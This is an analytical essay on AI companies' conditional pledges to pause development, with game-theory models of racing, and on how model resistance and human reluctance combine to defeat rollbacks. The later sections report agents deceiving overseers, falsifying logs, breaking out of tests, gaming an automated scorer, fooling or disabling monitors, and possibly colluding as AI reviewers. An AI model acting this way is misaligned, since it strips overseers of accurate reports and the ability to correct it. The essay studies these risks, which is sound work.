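The best-known pledge to pause is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict precautions. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the precautions for a level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It also said that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments first. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, described the pledge as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

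The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the pledge, describing the policy at the start as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote contained a wider exception, which remained in version 2.2 (May 2025). If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent precautions, Anthropic might relax its own, because it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

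| Version | When Anthropic would stop | How rivals' conduct affects the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its precautions fall behind its models | No effect, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Whenever neither the required precautions nor interim ones are adequate | Anthropic may lower its precautions if a rival poses a serious risk without equivalent ones |
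| 3.0, February 2026 | When it has a clear lead, or when all its leading rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match | The promise applies only in those two situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Version 2.2 also had the clearest rule on models already in use. If Anthropic could not make a released model safe enough, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, though it expected to do this rarely. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no conditions for withdrawing a released model. Its promises to delay development or deployment apply only to "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

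In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, which it presented as a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has stronger wording but still leaves the decision to pause entirely to the company.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Finally, a single company might be unable to take some of the precautions for the highest levels. RAND, a research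 organisation, had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the highest levels loosely enough to comply, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong precautions, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

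Anthropic had already considered careless rivals in 2023 and refused to treat them as an excuse, so giving up the pledge partly because of competition looks like time inconsistency. It learned something after 2023 about how ambiguous its tests would be, and changing a policy in response to new evidence is reasonable, but ambiguous tests are a better argument for changing the thresholds than for making the pause depend on rivals.

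Critics objected mostly to the loss of trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes an admission that Anthropic had given people the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic there replied that employees had explicitly told him so more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it might not keep, but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse.

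Anthropic followed its own procedure for the change. Since 2023 the policy had allowed the board to amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic also made the change before reaching the levels at which it expected the old rules to become unworkable. But a promise that a company can rewrite shortly before it falls due does not bind the company. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them in 2026. The later versions give outsiders somewhat more power. Since April the Trust can request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval.

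### OpenAI's clause on rivals and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's earlier footnote, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

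In May 2024, both companies and 14 others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged, at a summit in Seoul. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, with no exception for rivals. The later exceptions are hard to reconcile with this promise, since they allow a company to continue at a level of risk it would otherwise reject. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

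The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025, though not all were original signatories. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The dispute brought Google some bad publicity, but the model stayed on the market.

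### Why each company prefers to continue

A simple game with two companies shows why a promise to pause is not enough on its own. Each company chooses whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell lists company A's payoff first and company B's second.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to pause together.

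Suppose that a company that continues pays a penalty *F*. Its payoffs from continuing fall to 4 − *F* and 1 − *F*, so pausing is better once *F* exceeds 1. If the company pays the penalty only with probability *q*, because it might escape detection or punishment, pausing is better when

*q* × *F* > 1.

A penalty of 5 is more than the company could gain in any outcome, but it still fails to deter if the chance of having to pay it is less than one in five. An inspector raises that chance (*q*) but deters nobody if the penalty (*F*) is zero.

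Even without a penalty, companies may keep an agreement to pause if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that each company stops pausing for good once the other has broken the agreement. Pausing every time is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and breaking the agreement is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so keeping it is better for a company if *d* is greater than one third. This only works if each company can see what the other did. It also fails if one breach could give a company a permanent lead, because the rival then has no later round in which to retaliate.

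The payoffs might also favor pausing more than this. A company that continues alone may fear an accident with its own model, which would lower its payoff from 4 to, say, 2. It would then prefer to pause if it expected its rival to pause. If the rival pauses with probability *x*, pausing is worth 3*x* and continuing is worth 1 + *x*, so pausing is better when *x* exceeds one half. The companies would then need reassurance about each other more than they would need penalties. There is some reason to think their payoffs have moved in this direction. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July that models in testing did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. But a company can fear accidents and still expect to gain more than it loses by being first.

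### Racing with more or less safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a less extreme choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

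If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*n* × *e*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team raises it to 67 percent. If two teams have only half that enmity, both choose full safety.

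When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team needs just enough speed to keep the second team from overtaking it. If its lead is *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A team with a small lead over a hostile rival therefore takes few precautions, and it takes none if the two are tied. Similarly, one promise in Anthropic's version 3.0 is to delay a model only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

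In this model of the race, knowing more about capabilities increases the danger on average. This complicates the case for openness between companies. Evidence that a rival has stopped can make it easier for others to stop, but evidence that the rival is only a month behind may make them hurry. Ideally, an inspection scheme would show whether a company has stopped without revealing how close it is to its rivals.

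### Whether a lone pause helps a less careful rival

The strongest argument for conditional promises is that a careful company may do harm by stopping alone, because a less careful one could then build the dangerous system first. Whether a pause does harm depends on how much it raises the rival's chance of being first. Suppose the careful company has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds the system first, and its rival has a 10 percent chance if the rival does. If the two are equally likely to be first without a pause, the overall risk is 7.5 percent. If the careful company could reduce its own risk to 2 percent by pausing to improve its safeguards, the pause would lower the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of being first stayed below about 69 percent.

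If the rival is much more reckless, with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the limit falls to about 55 percent. A long pause in a close race could easily exceed that limit, but a pause of a week or two, such as those OpenAI made in 2026, probably would not. If the rival is as careful as the company was before the pause, pausing always lowers the overall risk. The argument therefore supports limiting long pauses when a reckless competitor is close behind, but gives much less support for avoiding short ones.

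Every company can also tell itself that it is the careful one. Anthropic and OpenAI could both follow this argument and continue, each because it distrusts the other. An outsider would need to compare their safeguards to know whether either was right.

Anthropic's conditions for pausing are hard to meet. Its promise to match its rivals' precautions applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, has adequate safeguards. If five such competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of having adequate safeguards, there would be only about a 33 percent chance that all five did. One careless company would release Anthropic from this promise. Its other promise applies only when it has a clear lead. Anthropic has therefore made no promise to pause in a close race with a careless rival, when the temptation to skip precautions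 is likely to be strongest.

A promise to pause only if a rival pauses protects a company from the worst outcome in the pause game, which is to stop while the rival continues. But the company is still tempted to continue after the rival stops, because its payoff is then 4 rather than 3. The promise therefore needs to be backed by a penalty for breaking it or by future benefits that the company would lose.

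### Pausing together, and antitrust law

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for AI companies to pause work together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would all resume only after the danger had been analysed and adequate precautions were in place.

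Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, companies pause voluntarily and face only public pressure if they refuse. In the second, developers sign an agreement with one another, which might include penalties. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells them when to pause. In the strongest, a law requires the tests and the pauses. In the pause game, the shared auditor mainly raises *q*, while a contract or a law can also raise *F*.

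Competitors who agree to stop developing products may break antitrust law, which generally forbids them to agree to limit output. In the United States, a safety motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A narrow, temporary pause after a failed safety test is easier to defend than a ban on price competition, but a company's lawyers could not be sure of winning.

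An independent auditor would reduce the antitrust risk by keeping companies from exchanging commercial plans directly, but the agreement between them would remain. A law ordering the pause would be much safer, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. Companies can also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules.

### The undertakings of 2026

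In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it had no legal force.

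| Undertaking | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Bad publicity | Work with outside evaluators under way |
| OpenAI's matching pledge | The evaluators | Bad publicity | A pilot with METR and Redwood, finished before the pledge |
| Coordination on the pace of progress | Nobody yet | None | No agreement publicly known |
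| White House accord | External auditors and board committees | No legal penalty | No audit publicly known |

Only a commitment to coordinate on pace would directly require anyone to slow down, and the companies have not made one. Their other commitments mostly make it more likely that somebody notices a problem, which raises *q* but leaves *F* close to zero. Even the gain in *q* depends on what evaluators may publish, and in the summer's pilot, OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the public summary.

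The accord may have more force than its legal status suggests. The government had shown with Claude Fable 5 that it could make a company withdraw a model within hours, and a company that ignored a promise to the president might fear similar treatment. But a company cannot tell which breaches would lead to this penalty, and the government might impose it for reasons unrelated to safety.

Amodei wants more than voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, and for risk assessments that cover models used only inside companies. In the pause game, a penalty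 that applies to both companies raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3, so a developer can sincerely want a law that forces it to do what it would not do alone.

Anthropic has also promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei is due to decide that month whether to begin the postponed training, and nobody outside the company can overrule him.

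### What a promise can do without a penalty

An unenforceable promise may still change what a company does, because its safety staff can cite it when they argue for precautions. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons, because it had promised to have them in place before releasing sufficiently capable models. It activated the filters in May 2025, and other companies have built similar ones. Anthropic might have built them without the promise, however.

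The same month, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard it was about to meet, excluding theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that run its models. It said the dangers in question did not require protection against such people. That may be right, but a company facing its own deadline can lower its requirements as well as improve its precautions, and Anthropic did both.

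Anthropic responded to smaller failures in a similar way. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were less informative. Outsiders would probably never have known about the delay otherwise, so the disclosure is some evidence that staff took the policy seriously.

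Companies can also meet safety goals they have not promised to meet. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes safety targets that it calls non-binding. One was to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this target in October, almost three months early. But the work improved a product and did not require Anthropic to stop selling anything, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would keep a costly promise.

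Recruitment gives companies another reason to behave well. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in these practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the effect is usually good, but he suspects that some candidates praise the practices because they want the job. This could mislead the other companies about how much the practices matter.

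The same pressure should have hurt Anthropic when it weakened its pledge in February. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. Yet investors readily bought its shares when it listed nine months later. The shares then rose on news of its November delay, so investors may sometimes welcome caution. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted differently to a long pause that reduced revenue.

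The most systematic check of companies' promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration began obtaining from AI companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they kept secret, so the scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. The study also cannot show how much the companies would have done without the commitments. None of the eight required a company to pause, and a promise to pause would probably have been harder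 to keep than any of them.

A voluntary promise can also become law. Anthropic argues that policies like its own helped shape the rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 creates the first legal penalty for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, and at the sales rate Anthropic reported in August, a pause that cut its sales by even 1 percent would cost it more than that each day. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. To help meet these laws, Anthropic uses a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

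Anthropic's stock market listing may matter more. A listed company that misleads investors about safety risks a much larger penalty. Boeing, for example, paid $200 million over its statements about the 737 MAX. However, securities law mainly punishes false or misleading statements, and a company that openly changes its policy has not necessarily made one. Investors could therefore sue Anthropic more easily for claiming a safeguard it lacks than for dropping one it had promised.

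## Whether human reluctance and model resistance occur together

Penalties, laws and promises can make a company more willing to order a rollback, but they don't make a model accept one. In the recent cases, usually either the company's willingness or the model's acceptance was in doubt, but not both. xAI kept Grok's image editor running, though there is no sign that Grok would have resisted its removal. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, and the company then stopped part of its training. A plan to deploy AI reversibly must also allow for cases where the model resists and the people in charge hesitate. Such cases will be more common if the same conditions cause both.

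### What overlap does to a single rollback

Suppose a model resists correction with probability 0.1 and the people in charge are reluctant to roll it back with probability 0.3. These probabilities are invented. If the two are independent, a rollback works with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the model resists only where people are already reluctant, it never blocks a rollback that people are willing to make, so a rollback works with probability 0.70.

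| Outcome | Independent | Resistance only where people are reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| People willing, model compliant (rollback works) | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| People reluctant, model compliant | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| People willing, model resists | 0.07 | 0 |
| People reluctant, model resists | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Overlap makes a single rollback slightly more likely to succeed, because resistance cannot spoil a rollback that nobody was going to order. In general, if resistance has probability *a*, reluctance has probability *b* and both occur together with probability *j*, a rollback works with probability

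1 − *a* − *b* + *j*.

Any increase in *j* adds the same amount to the chance of success and to the chance of a double failure.

The double failure matters where one safeguard is meant to compensate for the other. Willing staff can often overcome a model that resists, if they will take expensive steps such as cutting the power to a data centre. A compliant model partly compensates for reluctant managers, because it obeys a filter or a usage limit and does not hide its faults while they decide. When both safeguards fail, neither remedy is available, and in this example overlap raises the chance of that from 0.03 to 0.10.

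### Several safeguards with a shared weakness

The effect is larger when a developer relies on several safeguards. Suppose that a test before release, monitoring afterwards and a rollback each fail with probability 0.2. If they are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Now add a probability of 0.1 that the company is reluctant enough to disable all three, by lowering the pass mark for the test, explaining away the alarms and never ordering the rollback. The chance that everything fails becomes

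0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107,

about 13 times as high.

Part of the increase arises because each safeguard now fails more often, with probability 0.28. Three independent safeguards with that failure rate would all fail with probability 0.022. The shared weakness accounts for the rest of the increase, a factor of nearly five.

Improving the individual safeguards then achieves very little. Halving each safeguard's own failure rate, from 0.2 to 0.1, lowers the total only to 0.101, and adding a fourth safeguard does no better. Halving the chance of reluctance lowers the total to 0.058. Reluctance might only partly disable the safeguards. If it raised each failure rate to 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.029, still more than three times the figure for independent safeguards.

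### How much models resist now

No one can reliably quantify model resistance, but there is some evidence about the form it takes. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

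The attack on Hugging Face a month later was worse in scale and coordination. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that agents falsified records of what they had done and repeatedly tried to alter the logs, mostly without success. Investigators found three to six occasions on which an agent briefly considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did. But most of the deception had the modest purpose of fooling an automated scorer. The agents already had the answers to their test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which it never did.

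Falsifying a log counts as resistance in the sense that matters for a rollback, because a false log misleads investigators whatever the model's reason for writing it. It is still a much weaker form of resistance than fighting removal. GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 were both withdrawn without any known resistance, and there is no public record of a model preventing its developer from withdrawing it.

### Capability

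Two safeguards can fail at the same time because of a common cause. Capability is the most obvious candidate, because a more capable model earns more money and takes over more work, which makes it harder to withdraw. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1 percent in February.

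If Anthropic stopped using its best model altogether, it would therefore lose revenue, and its engineers would lose their main tool, perhaps while they were trying to repair the fault. The loss would be smaller than the figures suggest, because an older Claude could do some of the work, and the share of code a model writes is a poor measure of the value of its contribution. But the figures do show how quickly a developer can come to depend on its own model.

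The same work gives a model access to the systems it would need to resist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

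A common cause, such as high capability, can make model resistance and human reluctance more likely to occur together. In an invented example, half of all models are ordinary, with a 0.02 chance of resistance and a 0.1 chance that people are reluctant to withdraw them. The other half are highly capable, with chances of 0.18 and 0.5. Within each group the two failures are independent, so the chance of both is 0.002 for an ordinary model and 0.09 for a highly capable one, which averages 0.046. If the failures were independent across all models, the chance of both would be 0.03, the product of their average chances of 0.1 and 0.3.

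Capability gives a model the means to resist withdrawal, but whether it resists depends on the inclinations it acquired in training. If alignment improved as fast as capability, resistance might not increase at all. Developers also tend to guard their most capable models most closely. For example, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mainly covered its most advanced models. There is good evidence that capability increases both how much would be lost by withdrawing a model and the model's power to resist. The evidence that more capable models resist more often is much weaker.

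### Hidden evidence

A model that conceals its faults weakens both safeguards, because concealment is a form of resistance and also leaves the people in charge with too little evidence to order a withdrawal. The developer in the earlier example acted only on warnings with more than a 15 percent chance of being right. If a model had hidden enough evidence to make a warning's chance of being right look like 10 percent instead of 20, the developer would have kept the model in service.

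People whom a model has deceived about its danger are not reluctant to withdraw it, but it stays in service anyway, and a conscientious company could do no more about it than a careless one. More often, concealment would probably be incomplete and leave an ambiguous record. A company that wants to keep selling the model could then choose a harmless explanation, as Merck did with naproxen.

Companies have missed serious misconduct even when the models hid it badly. OpenAI did not catch the intrusion at Hugging Face when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and Gizmodo suggests that they might have gone completely unnoticed without that announcement. A model that was trying hard to stay hidden would have had a good chance of evading the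 monitoring in use in early 2026. According to METR, real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour during the Frontier Risk Report period, but they varied in quality, and agents could disable or fool them.

### Attachment and persuasion

The protest over GPT-4o showed that users may defend a model that has done nothing to enlist them. They may also misjudge what they are defending. Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by sending identical messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 scripted conversations about mental health or companionship. They ran each conversation five times per model and had an AI judge score all 2,100 responses.

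The three models' average empathy scores ranged only from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o's crisis recognition score was 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was safer in another respect, because it was less likely to give advice that should come from a professional. Its defenders could have cited that advantage, but someone who talks to a chatbot about their own life is unlikely to notice the difference in either crisis recognition or advice.

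The study has clear limits. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, and the version of GPT-4o available to outside developers was not necessarily the one people mourned. The scores also came from the researchers' own assessment software. Even so, users' affection is evidently a poor guide to whether a model is safe to keep.

Replika, an AI companion app, provoked a similar reaction in 2023 when its maker removed erotic role-play. Lai cites research in which users described the change as equivalent to their companion's death. This was the removal of a single feature, so even a correction much smaller than withdrawal can create determined opponents.

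Attachment alone makes people reluctant to withdraw a model but doesn't make the model resist. It becomes a cause of both if the model can use it, or can argue effectively for its own survival. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current models argue. They compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again.

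The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped to choose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points. Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people.

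The AI system's advantage over coached debaters seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the proportion of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

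In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a misaligned AI system could influence the people who audit it, but their experiments do not show this happening. The researchers told the systems to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers who had little at stake and talked alone to a stranger. A company deciding whether to withdraw a model would hear from several people, some of whom would know the model's faults well. There is no publicly known case of a model talking its developer out of a withdrawal.

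The effect also faded with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This fading would give little protection in an emergency, because companies make emergency decisions in days. Engineers who work with a model every day could also hear its arguments again before the effect wore off. Limiting what a model can write to the people deciding its future might be a better protection, since restricting the AI systems' messages to human length and speed removed their advantage over the coached debaters.

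### AI systems that assess other AI systems

Developers and outside investigators increasingly need AI to check AI, because the models produce more text than people can read. Anthropic even used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude was leading. If the checking model shares a fault with the model it checks, it can miss the fault and give the people in charge a reassuring report.

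The Hugging Face investigation came close to this. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research had six days to review thousands of pages of agents' transcripts. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack. Platformer reports that the researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They also thought reading about agents working together might have made the model more likely to collude.

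METR did find a milder problem with AI-written summaries. In one case, an agent in the attack had disguised a malicious change to another company's code as an innocuous one, and the AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second AI to review the summary, and that AI suggested that the first might have been too harsh. METR had no specific evidence that either AI had played down the deception on purpose. But an accidentally lenient summary is just as misleading to a manager who reads nothing else.

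An AI judge can also respond to tone more than substance. Keeman and Keeman cite earlier research in which features such as apologetic wording shifted AI judges' safety preferences by up to 98 percent. They tried to avoid this by giving their judge detailed clinical criteria, but the problem applies to any automated safety review.

If models of the same family run the tests before release, monitor the product and investigate incidents, a shared blind spot could make all three safeguards fail, as reluctance did in the earlier calculation. A developer can lower this risk by using a rival's model for these checks, although models trained on similar data may share some faults. It can also have people read a random sample of the original records. This is slow and expensive, but METR's researchers discovered the misleading summary by looking more closely at what the agent had done.

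### Misconduct that everyone can see

Open misconduct has the opposite effect, because it gives people the evidence they need to act. The pauses of 2026 followed break-ins that nobody could deny. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to his own company. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. According to Platformer, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

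Whether the two failures occur together therefore depends largely on how much resistance is hidden. Suppose again that a model resists with probability 0.1. People fail to act with probability 0.1 if the resistance is open and 0.6 if it is hidden, counting those who fail to act because they were deceived. If a share *h* of all resistance is hidden, both safeguards fail with probability

0.1 × (0.1 + 0.5*h*).

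With these numbers, the probability that both failures occur is 0.01 if all resistance is open and 0.06 if all of it is hidden. It exceeds 0.03, the probability if the failures were independent, only when more than two-fifths of resistance is hidden (*h* > 0.4).

Most known misconduct has been clumsy. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* presents the brazenness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as somewhat reassuring. But people can only describe the cheating they have caught, so the known cases are weak evidence about the value of *h*. Correcting models may also raise *h*, through the weakness that Anthropic admitted in its plan for repeated audits and retraining.

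Even when a model misbehaves openly, people who agree on what it did can still disagree about whether the cause was the model, the test or the company's security. Only the first is a reason to withdraw the model. The law professor Klonick (2026) disputed that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach was that AI had gone rogue. She thought companies' self-serving hype was leading regulators towards the wrong remedies.

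### Shlegeris's doubt, and what happened in 2026

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that developers might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. He discussed the argument in Consistently Candid's *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*, a podcast episode about limiting the harm a misaligned AI could do.

A company could keep using a model that had tried to escape. It might dismiss one attempt among millions of ordinary tasks as a fluke, or as imitation of the science fiction in the model's training data. Engineers could retrain the model until the behaviour stopped, without knowing whether they had removed its cause. Meanwhile, the company's customers and its own staff would still want the model, and a rival might be a few months behind.

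The events of 2026 partly support his view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted this model and barred its researchers from using it, which is about as complete a withdrawal as a developer can make without deleting the model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers used and which played a smaller part in the attack, stayed in service. Within two months OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, which was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo accused the leading companies of claiming to support a slowdown while they continued to train and release new models.

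Companies may withdraw models only when doing so costs them little revenue, or they may withdraw the model most to blame. The attack is consistent with both explanations, because the model most to blame was also the one that earned nothing.

The misconduct also differed from the kind Shlegeris had in mind, because the agents broke out to do well in a test. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the version on sale, with its full safeguards, was much less dangerous. A popular product that tried to escape from its developer, even with all its safeguards on, would be a proper test of his argument, but there is no public report of one.

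### Refusals that nobody announces

The public record may make companies look more willing to withdraw products than they are. Customers notice when a product disappears, so the developer has to say something. When managers consider a withdrawal and decide against it, outsiders see no sign of the decision.

Suppose that companies receive 100 warnings that justify a withdrawal, act on 70 and refuse to act on 30. If all the withdrawals become public but only a tenth of the refusals do, outsiders will know of 70 withdrawals and 3 refusals. They will estimate the refusal rate at about 4 percent when it is 30 percent. Cases in which a model hid its misconduct and its developer chose not to investigate further are the least likely to become public, because neither the model nor the company would reveal them. The small number of known cases that combine model resistance with human reluctance is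 therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

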